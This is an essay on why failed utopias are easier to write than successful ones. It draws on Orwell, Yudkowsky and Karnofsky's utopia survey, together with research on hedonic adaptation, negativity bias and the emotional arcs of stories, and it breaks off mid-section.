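# Why failed utopias are easier to write than successful ones, and what that shows about human values

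## Utopias, theories of value and the question that joins them

A utopia is an imaginary society that its author presents as far better than the real one. Thomas More gave the form its name with *Utopia* in 1516, and later writers have used it to argue for socialism, for rule by scientists, for the education of women and for the four-hour working day. Readers have long complained that hardly anyone would want to live in the societies these books describe.

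George Orwell, writing in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), called favourable utopias "invariably unappetising" and suspected that people can describe happiness only by contrast with something worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, argued in *Serious Stories* (2009) that every utopia in philosophy, fiction or religion has been, to some degree, a place where you would not want to live. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that he had asked several hundred people to rate utopias on a five-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4. He thought this was because such descriptions sound "dull, homogeneous and alien".

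The three accounts are not independent, since Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both cite Orwell. Only Karnofsky has numbers, and they are weak evidence because he wrote some of the descriptions himself and an average a little under 4 can still be a favourable score. No one could check a claim about every utopia, either. But their disappointment is more interesting than a conservative's would be, because all three would have liked the opposite to be true. Orwell was a socialist who wanted a better society, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky hope for a very good long-run future and went looking for a picture of one.

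### Utopia, eutopia, dystopia

More formed the word "utopia" from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place". In English it sounds exactly like *eutopia*, from *eu*, "good" or "happy", and the pun dates from the first edition. The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia* reprints a prefatory poem from the four editions of 1516 to 1518 that More helped produce. In the poem, the island itself boasts that Plato only sketched his city in words, whereas Utopia has carried out the plan with laws and men, and so deserves the name "Eutopie". The poem's author is unknown, but may well have been More. Orwell accepted only the first sense of the word, a place that does not exist.

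Scholars have since tried to separate the two senses. Lyman Tower Sargent, a political scientist who spent decades cataloguing utopian literature, gives the usual academic definitions in *In Defense of Utopia* (2006). He defines a utopia as any non-existent society that a writer describes in considerable detail. It is a eutopia if the author intended readers of the time to see it as considerably better than their own society, and a dystopia if the author intended them to see it as considerably worse. Sargent concedes that most people use "utopia" to mean a eutopia.

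His definitions depend on what the author intended, which suits a bibliographer, but they include no word for a world that really is good, whatever anyone intended. The complaint about utopias needs such a word, and Yudkowsky uses "eutopia". Here, a *utopia* is a described society that the author presents as far better than the author's own, whether or not readers agree. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* (1890), set in a gentle socialist England, is a utopia even if a reader would hate living there. A *eutopia* is a world that really is very good. It has no standard example, because the dispute is over whether any book contains one.

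A *dystopia* is a society that the author means readers to find bad, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The word is older than the genre. John Stuart Mill used it in the House of Commons in 1868 for policies "too bad to be practicable", and Sargent reports a use from 1747. A *failed utopia* is a world that was built to realise some ideal but turns out bad because the ideal left something out. The familiar example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), whose World State has achieved peace, wealth and steady contentment, yet readers recoil from it. Most failed utopias are also dystopias, because their authors want readers to recoil. But not all dystopias are failed utopias. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, nobody in charge of the state is trying to make its people happy.

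An author's sincere approval is no evidence that a world is good, and some of the nastier Victorian utopias are far from eutopias. In *The origins of dystopia* (2010), the historian Gregory Claeys mentions William Hay's *Three Hundred Years Hence* (1881), which depicts a supposedly happy future from which black people have entirely disappeared.

Sargent is irritated by the idea that a utopia has to be perfect, and he has a point. More's islanders enslave people for leaving town without permission, and Edward Bellamy changed the future society of *Looking Backward* (1888) in a sequel. H. G. Wells described the world of *Men Like Gods* (1923) as changing rapidly. Yet Orwell picked out that novel as a place where nobody would want to live, and he accused the favourable utopias as a group of "postulating perfection". If Sargent is right about the books, a society that never changes cannot be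 the only thing that puts readers off.

### From utopias to dystopias

In the twentieth century literary attention moved from utopias to dystopias. Claeys finds an earlier such turn after the French Revolution, when satirists attacked the philosopher William Godwin's hopes for a society governed by reason, and he dates the modern one from the closing decades of the nineteenth century. The two great hopes of the utopian novel at that time were socialism and eugenics (the selective breeding of human beings), and both began to appear in fiction as threats. Wells wrote in both modes, depicting a slave state in *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) and a scientific elite in *A Modern Utopia* (1905). After the First World War came Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1921, and then the dystopias of Huxley and Orwell, in a period when writers could draw on the example of totalitarian governments. Writers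 also continued to produce positive utopias. The psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Walden Two*, about a small community run on behavioural science, in 1948, and Fitting (2009), in *A Short History of Utopian Studies*, describes a revival in the 1970s, most of it published as science fiction. Stock (2022), in *Twentieth-Century Utopian Literature*, places Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) in that revival, among books that rejected utopia as a blueprint but kept it as a dream.

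This history suggests that the complaint may have arisen simply because readers who had seen Stalin and Hitler at work lost their taste for planned societies. That must be part of the explanation, and it is a good reason not to treat the number of dystopias as evidence about human values. But it explains less well why Orwell thought heaven as great a flop as utopia, since no government had tried to build heaven.

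### What a theory of value is

A theory of value is an account of what makes a life or a world good in itself. Wealth is the stock example of something good only as a means to other things, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask why pleasure is good. Eventually we must reach something that is good for its own sake, where the only answer is "it just is". Philosophers call this intrinsic value. Yudkowsky and writers close to him call it *terminal* value and contrast it with *instrumental* value, the value a thing has as a means.

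Anyone who designs a utopia has to separate means from ends, because a better world can drop a means once it has another route to the same end. Pain is hard to classify. Yudkowsky points out that people born unable to feel it have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns, so pain is clearly useful. If pain is good only because it is useful, a world that replaces it with a painless warning system loses nothing. But if bearing pain well is part of what makes some lives good, that world has lost something of value, and a designer who treated pain as only a means will not have noticed.

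Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, meaning what is good for a person, into three families. The division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reviews the arguments for and against each family.

*Hedonism*, which dates back to ancient Greece, is the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known modern defenders, measured pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration. Imagine a soul choosing between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels a very faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life would be better. Another objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which would give you, for the rest of your life, the experience of writing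 a great novel or bringing about world peace, without your ever knowing that you were in it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that people want to do things and not only have the experience of doing them. Hedonists have replies to these objections, and according to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers now dismiss the view too quickly.

*Desire theories* identify a good life with satisfied preferences. They handle the machine well, because a person who wanted to write a novel and only hallucinated doing so has not got what she wanted. Economists like them too, because they can infer preferences from choices without measuring feelings. But people can want almost anything. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A desire theorist has to say either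 that counting grass is the best life for her or that something is wrong with her desire. Another objection, from Aristotle, is that the theory reverses the order of explanation, since people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and it isn't worth doing because they want it.

*Objective list theories* identify several goods, typically including friendship and knowledge, without reducing them to pleasure or desire. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes life, health, truth, beauty, love, freedom, "adventure and novelty" and a good reputation. Critics find such lists élitist because they imply that a thing can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Critics can also show that a list is incomplete by naming one more thing that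 makes people better off, and readers attack utopias in much the same way.

A theory of well-being does not by itself settle what makes a whole world good. *Welfarists* believe that nothing matters except how well lives go for those who live them, so for them it settles most of the question. Others believe that justice, or the existence of wild nature, also makes a world better, apart from any effect on well-being.

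### How a theory implies a world

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore tested hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, by comparing two worlds. The first contains pleasure but nothing else of value, so it has no knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral qualities. The second contains all of these and very slightly less pleasure. If hedonism is true, the first world is better. Moore found that absurd and concluded that hedonism is false.

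The first of Moore's worlds is a failed utopia in miniature. If the theory is right, a certain world is very good, but on inspection that world does not seem very good, so the theory is wrong, or at least incomplete. Moore did the inspecting in a sentence. A novelist has to show what people do in the morning, how they fall in love, what they quarrel about and how they die, which gives readers many more chances to notice the absence of a good that the theory left out. *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (Sand, 2024) quotes Krishan Kumar's reading of More at length. Kumar thinks the novelty of *Utopia* was that More showed readers a complete working society, where others argued from general principles.

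A story could therefore seem to test a theory of value, but each step of that reasoning is open to challenge. The author may have failed to depict the world the theory implies, or the reader may dislike the depicted world for a reason unrelated to how good it would be to live there. There are also disputes that no story could settle. A hedonist and a desire theorist, for example, may agree that a good life consists of pleasant experiences and differ only over what makes those experiences good, so they would write the same utopia.

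### Three questions in one complaint

The complaint about utopias runs together three questions that need separate answers.

The question of why good worlds read badly is about books and their readers. A plot needs trouble, a novel has room for only a few ways of life, and readers may distrust an author who tells them that everyone is happy. These explanations could all be correct without showing what is good.

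Yudkowsky takes the pattern to show that people value many different things, and that a future missing just one of them could lose nearly all its worth. Someone might accept that bad utopias always leave something out and still doubt that the loss is so great.

*Serious Stories* gives reasons both for and against using stories to test a theory of value. Yudkowsky once imagined a future in which a safe artificial intelligence grants every wish, and noticed that no stories could happen there. He later thought he should have taken this as a sign that he would not want to live in it. But he also insists that the best story and the best life meet different criteria, since a life doesn't seem emptier for having no assassins in it. If he is right on both points, failing to find a story in a utopia is some evidence against the theory behind it, but it is hard to say how much.

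The critic Fredric Jameson would reject the test altogether. In passages that Fitting quotes, he calls it a mistake to approach utopias as visions of happy worlds, and holds that the best ones "are those that fail the most comprehensively", because the failure makes readers aware of how confined their imaginations are. That may be a good way to read More, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a good world can be described. The useful evidence for that would be a *success story*, one set in a good world where its readers would, on reflection, want to live.

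## Happiness without contrast or conflict

Orwell's December 1943 essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (also titled *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*) starts with Charles Dickens, whom Orwell thought almost unique among modern writers in giving a convincing picture of happiness. His main example was the Christmas dinner of the Cratchits, the poor clerk's family in *A Christmas Carol*, and he wanted to know why that dinner is convincing when whole utopias aren't.

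### Orwell's argument from contrast

Orwell argued that the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are in high spirits because for once they have enough to eat. Pawnshops and sweated labour are in the background, Tiny Tim has a tubercular leg, and Christmas comes only once a year. Their happiness is convincing because it is incomplete. From this Orwell concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast with effort or pain. A permanently happy society has neither, so even a gifted writer will fail to describe one.

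Orwell gives several examples of utopias that fail to make happiness appealing. Wells removes ignorance, war, poverty, dirt and disease, as Orwell also wanted to do, but the result is a hygienic garden suburb that Orwell thought people would enter politics to prevent. Everyone in Morris's *News from Nowhere* is kind and reasonable, yet Orwell found that the book leaves an impression of "watery melancholy". Jonathan Swift savages the human race in the earlier parts of *Gulliver's Travels*, but the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses he admires, are dreary. They have no quarrels or passions and seem rather glad to die. Descriptions of pure pleasure also fail. Voltaire calls a French king and his mistress "always happy" in their round of feasting, hunting and love-making, but Orwell thought anyone would sicken of it within weeks.

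These examples don't show that a lack of contrast is what makes happiness seem dull. Swift's horses avoid excesses of affection and choose their mates on eugenic principles, so a reader may find them dreary because they lack love. Voltaire's couple may be tiresome because they repeat themselves, and new pleasures would fix that just as well as hardship would.

It is also unclear how much Orwell was claiming. His general rule is about describing and imagining happiness. But he then compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache, and said they wanted to prolong something that had "only been valuable because it was temporary". That is a much stronger claim, about what is good. If it is true, a better writer could not have fixed Wells's utopia, because the life it describes would not be good.

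### Heaven and Hell

Orwell's best evidence comes from Christianity, whose writers have tried to describe both Hell and Heaven. They have described Hell in minute detail, and preachers like the Jesuit in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* have terrified their congregations with it. For Heaven they offer gold, precious stones and endless hymns, or they call it indescribable and fall back on words like "bliss". The liveliest passage about Heaven that Orwell could think of was by the early Christian author Tertullian, who counted watching the tortures of the damned among its chief joys.

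Contrast can't fully explain why Heaven reads more flatly than Hell. Orwell's explanation was that eternal bliss no longer has anything to contrast with, but Hell is eternal too. If feeling depended on contrast alone, the damned would get used to the fire just as the saved get used to the hymns, and Hell would read as flatly as Heaven. Pain must differ from pleasure in some way, perhaps by wearing off more slowly or being easier to put into words.

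Orwell noted that pre-industrial people pictured Heaven as endless rest because they were overworked. However long Heaven lasted, it would still contrast sharply with the lives of the people imagining it, but its inhabitants would eventually stop feeling that contrast.

### Why pain is easier to write

Yudkowsky ran into this problem when he tried to write fiction as a child. He made things go well for his characters, because that was what he wanted in real life, and the stories were bad. He stopped doing this after learning from the novelist Orson Scott Card that stories are about people's pain. Even then he kept setting up problems and solving them, until he read in a writing manual by Jack Bickham that every scene must end in disaster. He thinks some successful authors forget this lesson as they age, and that their books become horrible to read because they stop doing horrible things to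 their characters.

Yudkowsky holds that different criteria produce the best story and the best life, but he is puzzled that people who prefer joy to sadness in their own lives admire the *Iliad* and *Romeo and Juliet*. He tentatively offers two explanations. The first is that humans are built so that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause agony with one kick, whereas an equally intense pleasure would take a skilled lover hours, and Yudkowsky doubts that any pleasure is as intense as the pain of the torture used to extract confessions from accused witches. The second is that "stories have to shout". Print is a weak medium, so an author must exaggerate every event about tenfold before a reader feels anything. He suggests that the great stories may be tragedies because writers can't make happiness intense enough on the page.

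The rule about volume has some support from psychology, since living through an outcome is typically more intense than imagining it (Buechel, Zhang and colleagues, 2013, *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts*). But imagining would weaken pleasure as well as pain, so the rule favours tragedy only if pain starts out stronger. Yudkowsky also concluded that great stories are tragic from a list he chose himself. The puzzle would look smaller if the list included *Pride and Prejudice* and *A Midsummer Night's Dream*.

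### Feeling happiness, depicting it and holding a reader

Both essays treat three different claims as one. The strongest is that people need contrast to *feel* happy. If so, a permanently good world would leave its inhabitants numb, and readers are right to reject it. A weaker claim is that writers need contrast to *depict* happiness. The inhabitants may then be perfectly happy, but a reader can't tell from an accurate account of their lives. The weakest is that writers need trouble to *hold a reader's attention*. A reader might then believe the inhabitants are happy, and even wish to join them, but still put the book down.

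If people need contrast to feel happy, those whose circumstances improve permanently should drift back to their old level of happiness, and those who have come through a hardship should end up happier than those who never had one. If contrast is needed only to depict happiness, contented people should rate their own lives well above how strangers rate them after reading faithful accounts, and mentioning a past misfortune should narrow the gap. If the problem is that contentment doesn't hold readers' attention, readers should say they would live in a utopia but wouldn't keep reading about it.

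Karnofsky's survey is a little relevant to attention, because it used short descriptions with no plot that could drag, and they still didn't get high ratings. So a lack of plot is probably not the only thing wrong with utopias.

### Adaptation to good fortune

Psychologists have much evidence on whether feeling needs contrast. In 1975 Philip Brickman proposed that people judge their lives against their own recent past, so any improvement soon becomes the new standard and stops pleasing them. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, or the hedonic treadmill. On this theory, someone who eats caviar every morning ends up no happier than someone who eats cornflakes, and building a utopia would not make people lastingly happier.

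The best-known evidence for it is weak. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues compared lottery winners, paraplegic accident victims and ordinary Americans. The winners were only slightly happier than the ordinary group, and the difference could have been chance. The accident victims were less happy, though by less than one might expect. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on subjective well-being, lists the study's faults: small samples, modest prizes, a single measurement of each person and no replication. An influential 1984 review nonetheless reported that lottery winners were no happier than anyone else and quadriplegics no less happy.

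In a much better lottery study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 of a standard deviation, a small gain, but they found no sign that it faded over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hedonist might conclude that the money bought almost nothing, while someone who gives weight to people's own judgments of their lives would say that it bought a modest and lasting improvement.

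The evidence on better housing is more discouraging. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave extremely poor families prefabricated houses to replace their shacks of cardboard and tin. According to Replication Index's summary, the families stayed pleased with their houses, but their satisfaction with their quality of life rose and then fell all the way back within about 28 months. Replication Index suggests that people stop noticing a house, so when asked about life as a whole they think of their relationships, work and health. If so, the architecture that utopian authors tend to describe at length may do little to keep their citizens satisfied with life.

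Unemployment provides the most direct test of Orwell's strong claim. If happiness were relief, people who found work after unemployment should be happier than people who had never lost a job. Replication Index finds no such effect in the research. Satisfaction stays low during unemployment and recovers with a new job, but it doesn't overshoot.

The theory also doesn't fit some evidence on disability. A 2014 study described by Replication Index found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later, even decades after it began. If people simply got used to things, the number of years with the disability should have mattered more than the age at which it began. Replication Index's explanation is that people measure their lives against an ideal, and that people born with a disability form ideals that take it into account. This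 means that happiness doesn't depend on remembering something worse. But people born in a utopia would form their ideals there too, and might be no more satisfied with it than people are with the present world.

Research on love is less settled. Replication Index reports that the benefits of having a partner last, but *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Ed Diener and colleagues that found people adapt completely to marriage. Both could be right, since couples have usually been together for some time before they marry.

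Variety may also partly replace the hardship that Orwell thought happiness required. *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?* reports that people who spread their spending over more kinds of pleasure were in a better mood later on, while the total they spent made no difference. The effect was tiny, though about as large as that of being married in the same data. Happiness also tends to return to a personal baseline, which for most people is above neutral, according to the research that *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* summarises, so most people don't need relief from hardship to feel happy.

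The strong claim that people must be miserable before they can be happy is false as a general rule. Some improvements wear off and others last, and neither kind requires earlier misery. Yudkowsky also argues against the claim by saying he has never heard of people born unable to feel pain finding their lives unbearable for lack of pleasure. That is only an impression, and such people can still be lonely or bored.

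### Imagining happiness from the outside

The claim about depiction has better support, from an experiment with potato crisps. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked people to predict how much they would enjoy eating crisps before, after or instead of something much nicer (chocolate) or much nastier (sardines). They then ate the crisps and rated them. The other food strongly affected their predictions but not their enjoyment, according to the Harvard Gazette's *attentional collapse causes an inability to imagine future satisfaction* (2008). Gilbert's explanation was that a real experience demands attention, leaving little for comparisons. In *Consuming experience*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues likewise concluded from five experiments that people overestimate how much their enjoyment will depend on the alternatives.

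A reader of a utopia has to guess what a life would feel like without living it, so she will rely heavily on whatever comparison the author provides. Dickens put the pawnshops next to the Cratchits' goose, which gave the reader something worse to compare the dinner with. Wells removed all such comparisons. His citizens might enjoy their dinners as much as the Cratchits do, but the reader would still find their enjoyment harder to believe.

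This extrapolates from a few mouthfuls of food to a whole society, and it doesn't explain why readers' own troubles don't make Wells's world look attractive by comparison, as they ought to. Perhaps readers forget their troubles when absorbed in a book. But if the experiments do carry over, contrast matters more to the person imagining the happiness than to the person having it, which fits the weaker half of Orwell's argument and counts against the stronger half.

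### The greater force of bad events

For Hell to be easier to write about than Heaven, pain and pleasure must differ in some way. Psychologists have found one such difference, *negativity bias*, which means that bad events tend to affect people more than good ones. In long-term studies cited in *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?*, getting married raised happiness by about 5 per cent and winning a lottery by 0.5 per cent, while becoming unemployed lowered it by 8 per cent and losing a spouse by 12. These events are not matched in size, and being widowed has no clear opposite. But the effects also differ in how long they last. People adapt faster to good events than to bad circumstances, according to the studies behind *Moderators of wellbeing interventions*, and Diener's review found that many people had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after years.

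Yudkowsky adds the often-cited figure that a loss hurts between 2 and 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. That figure is less reliable as a measure of how losses actually feel. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argue that people avoid losses partly because they mispredict how losses will feel. People consistently overestimate how bad they would feel, and for how long, after losing a job or a romantic partner or failing an exam. This hardly matters to an author, or even helps, because a reader of a sad story is also imagining a loss, and if she exaggerates it, the story will be more powerful.

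Negativity bias therefore explains much about Hell without implying that Heaven would be dull. It would also give authors a reason to write about bad societies even if good ones were delightful to live in.

### The shapes of popular stories

Researchers can use large collections of books to study whether readers insist on trouble. In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They slid a window of 10,000 words through each book and scored the words in it as happier or sadder to plot the book's mood from start to finish. Three statistical methods supported six basic curves: rise, fall, fall then rise, rise then fall, rise then fall then rise, and fall then rise then fall. Readers most often downloaded books whose mood rises then falls, books whose mood falls, rises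 and falls again, and books with two successive falls and recoveries. Books whose mood only rises were not among the most downloaded.

That result supports Card and Bickham less than it seems to, because Reagan and colleagues subtracted each book's average mood before comparing the curves. A story that swings between contentment and delight would have the same shape as one that swings between torture and relief. A book with a steady mood would become a flat line at zero and add nothing to the shapes their matrix method extracts, so the lack of a flat shape among the six is no evidence that readers dislike one. The sample was also rough. One of the two books closest to the pure rise was a nonfiction defence of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, and a few very popular titles influenced the download figures.

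In *Narrative reversals and story success*, Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) looked at average mood and counted reversals, the points where a text switches between getting more positive and getting more negative. They analysed 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels and 1,133 online fundraising pitches. The average film had about 14 reversals. Stories with more and larger reversals had higher ratings or more downloads, and pitches with them were more likely to reach their targets. The films with the most reversals had an expected rating about 1.4 stars higher, on a ten-star scale, than those with the fewest. The pattern held even among episodes of the same series. Still, reversals on their own account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in film ratings and 0.3 per cent for television.

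A reversal is a change of direction, so a story could have dozens without anyone in it being badly off. The finding about tone better supports the writing manuals. Knight and colleagues found that, with budget, genre, length and several other things held constant, films whose language was one standard deviation darker had ratings about 0.19 stars higher. A similar increase in the number or size of reversals went with a rise about half as large. Darker episodes and novels also did better, though the fundraising pitches showed no clear effect.

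This is the best evidence here that audiences like trouble for its own sake, but it is only a correlation, and good writers may happen to choose grim subjects. Counting negative words also doesn't distinguish suffering from bickering. In the romantic comedy *10 Things I Hate About You*, one of the worked examples, the mood turns negative, with words like "jerk", because a girl isn't allowed to date until her bad-tempered older sister does.

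### Striving and the sitcom

Yudkowsky himself suggested that a story may need striving but not pain. He describes a kind of bad story in which the villain gives up just before the final battle, apologises and becomes the hero's friend. Such a story lacks resistance, and making the hero suffer more beforehand would not obviously fix it.

Striving fits the findings on reversals at least as well as pain does, since anyone who attempts something difficult will have advances and setbacks. It fits the findings on dark language less well. Yudkowsky said the idea might be tested. The obvious test would give readers two versions of a story with the same goal, effort and setbacks, but with real suffering in only one. Knight and colleagues call for controlled experiments of this general kind.

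Striving probably can't be entirely painless. If a character doesn't mind failing, it is hard to see why she is trying, or why a reader should care. But minding is a long way from a disaster in every scene. Yudkowsky leans towards a world that still has broken legs and broken hearts but no longer has the kind of pain that breaks people, and he thinks one could write stories about it. (Whether people should go further and edit pain out of themselves is a separate matter, and he is unsure about it.)

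Sitcoms may already show that stories can hold an audience without serious hardship. Most are set in conditions that a medieval peasant would have considered paradise. Nobody goes hungry, hardly anyone dies, and the plot is about a misunderstanding, a rivalry at work or a dinner party that two people both think they are hosting, yet audiences watch for years. If life in a utopia would be like this, then utopias are quite easy to write, and the writers who find them impossible prefer stories about saving the world.

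Soap operas are a weaker example than sitcoms because they are full of murders, comas and car crashes. Sitcoms have pain too, since much of their comedy comes from humiliation and from people failing to get what they want. Still, they show that a story doesn't need suffering on the scale that Card and Bickham recommend, because small troubles will hold an audience that likes the characters.

Viewers who enjoy a sitcom wouldn't necessarily want to live in one. The characters rarely make lasting progress, because they have to be back where they started for the next episode, and a viewer may enjoy watching a man ruin his own wedding without wanting to be there. A sitcom also shows very little of the society outside the flat, whereas a utopia has to offer a tolerable way of life to everybody, not just to about six people.

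## One way of life described for everyone

Karnofsky thinks detailed descriptions of utopias go badly partly because they sound homogeneous. A utopia has to suit a whole population, but people live in a great many ways, a writer can depict only a few of them, and any one way of life appeals to a small fraction of readers. He also thinks these descriptions sound dull because they contain so little conflict, and alien because readers value things about their present lives that they can't easily name.

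### From a scene to a rule

All novels can show only a few lives, but most don't mislead readers by doing so. A reader of a novel about Manchester mill-owners doesn't conclude that everyone in England owns a mill, because she already knows something about England. She has no such knowledge of an invented country, so if the citizens in its one domestic scene spend the afternoon at choir practice, she will tend to assume that this is what people there do in the afternoon. The guide who traditionally shows a visitor round a utopia strengthens this impression by using "we" to explain everything.

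Real people would never all agree to sing in a choir. So a reader who believes that the whole nation sings will wonder what happens to those who would rather not. If the author doesn't explain, the reader may imagine brainwashing or secret police. Karnofsky suggests that this is why utopias often have a "totalitarian" feel. Almost any large change in how people live sounds like a loss of freedom when a reader imagines it applying to everybody.

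Readers are sometimes right to conclude that a utopia has only one way of life for everyone. More's Utopians wear clothes of the same pattern, and his narrator says that to know one of their cities is to know them all. More intended this uniformity, so a longer book with more scenes would only have confirmed it. An author can blame the limits of fiction only if they show one way of life but mean there to be many.

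### Walden Two

Karnofsky's example is Skinner's *Walden Two*, which he discusses through Wikipedia's summary. Community members work about four hours a day and can choose a new place to work each day. They have plenty of food and sleep, and spend the rest of their time on music, literature, chess or tennis. The only money is a system of points, which people earn by doing unpleasant jobs and spend on extra leisure. Karnofsky grants that each of these would be an improvement for most people. But when he pictured them together, he saw fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

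The more specific customs put Karnofsky off further. The community raises its children collectively, free affection is the norm, and thanking someone personally is taboo because the credit belongs to everyone. Members follow a "Walden Code" of self-control, and counsellors supervise their behaviour and help them keep to it. By then he was imagining a place where everyone seems afraid to object and nobody knows who is doing the enforcing.

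He had added some of this himself, since no one in the summary has to play tennis. But the code and the taboo do apply to everyone, and a reader who senses pressure there has understood the book. Skinner was open about it. Frazier, the community's founder in the novel, explains that members follow the code more carefully than people ever obeyed the old laws, yet feel free because the community has shaped what they want. A reader can object to that even if every member is happy. *Walden Two* is therefore a poor example of a harmless world that only sounds coercive.

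Skinner's Walden Two is a better example of how much depends on who has to live there. The novel describes a settlement of about a thousand people in an otherwise unchanged United States. Members are free to leave, and at the end some of the visitors join and others go home. In 1967 admirers of the book founded a real community, Twin Oaks in Virginia, which soon dropped most of Skinner's behaviourism but has lasted for more than half a century. So some people do want a life something like this one, and everyone else may be repelled partly by the thought of having no alternative.

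### Karnofsky's survey

Karnofsky ran his survey to find out whether anyone had described a utopia with broad appeal. He had hoped to find a social science of the subject, but the only relevant field, Utopian Studies, was mostly literary criticism. The main collection he found, Claeys and Sargent's *The Utopia Reader*, is nearly all fiction, much of it very old. He took the descriptions that appealed to him most, added some he had written, and showed them to several hundred people recruited through Positly, an online survey service. The respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left.

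No complete utopia averaged as high as 4 out of 5, but Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that the individual properties "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher.

Of the complete descriptions, the one about freedom did best. In it, people can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky hadn't expected a left-wing sample to prefer this, and the utopia he had written around government did very badly.

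In *What if AI development goes well*, Rory Gillis takes the result as evidence that utopias which ignore people's differences are unpopular. That may be right, but the winning description promised happiness, wealth and fulfilment as well as freedom. It also said that everyone was happy, which readers of a utopia are supposed to judge for themselves. Karnofsky tested a version without those three promises and it still came third, so freedom accounted for some of the appeal. But the rest of the top five all promised an end to scarcity, and people may value freedom most when they have the means to use it.

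The winning description also has no scenes of daily life, so respondents had little to dislike. It may have won because people want freedom, or because a description of freedom can leave out daily life. A researcher could test this by writing a detailed account of one family's life, then telling half the readers that everyone in the country lives this way and the other half that some people do. If readers object mainly to uniformity, the second group should like the country much better.

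### Why parts score higher than wholes

A gap between approval of the single properties and approval of the complete worlds would appear even if the worlds left out nothing people care about. If a description has ten features, and each puts off one reader in ten independently of the others, every feature has 90 per cent approval, but only about 35 per cent of readers (0.9 to the power of ten) will like all ten. With twenty features the figure is about 12 per cent. In practice the fall would be less steep because dislikes overlap. Someone who hates communal child-rearing, for example, probably won't like the ban on thanks either. But each added detail can still put off some readers who liked everything else.

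Single properties also have an unfair advantage, because a respondent who approves of a world without hunger can imagine keeping her own house, job and friends, whereas a complete utopia replaces them. Karnofsky used this to construct what he calls a maximally conservative utopia. He starts with the present world and removes cancer, then everything else that nearly everyone agrees is bad. Few people would object to the result or find it inspiring.

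A less flattering explanation comes from an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, which Karnofsky quotes in *Utopia links*. Hanson argues that people praise peace and justice because doing so makes them look good, but that they really crave fights in which they might rise at other people's expense. In his view, utopia offers little excuse for fighting, so their allegiance to it is "paper thin". That would explain why virtues scored high and places scored lower. It might even explain why the winning utopia had a free market in everything, although people would have less to compete for in a world where everyone can already afford whatever they want.

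Average ratings can't show which explanation is right. If respondents gave whole-number ratings, a mean of 4.5 implies that at least half of them gave the top mark, but a mean of 3.5 is much harder to interpret. Respondents could have split evenly between 3s and 4s, which would suggest that the utopia was a bit dull. Or half could have given it 5 and the other half 2, as one would expect if the way of life suits some people and not others. An author should be pleased with the second result. A commenter on *Icely's Shortform*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, similarly tells a writer who hesitates to describe a utopia because many readers might dislike it that no concrete utopia pleases everyone alive today, and that this is no reason not to try.

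### How much of a good thing people want

People also differ in how much they want of things nearly all of them consider good. *How much is enough in a perfect world* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of 2,392 people in nine countries and regions and then another 5,650 in 27 countries. Respondents chose their ideal level of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant only happiness.

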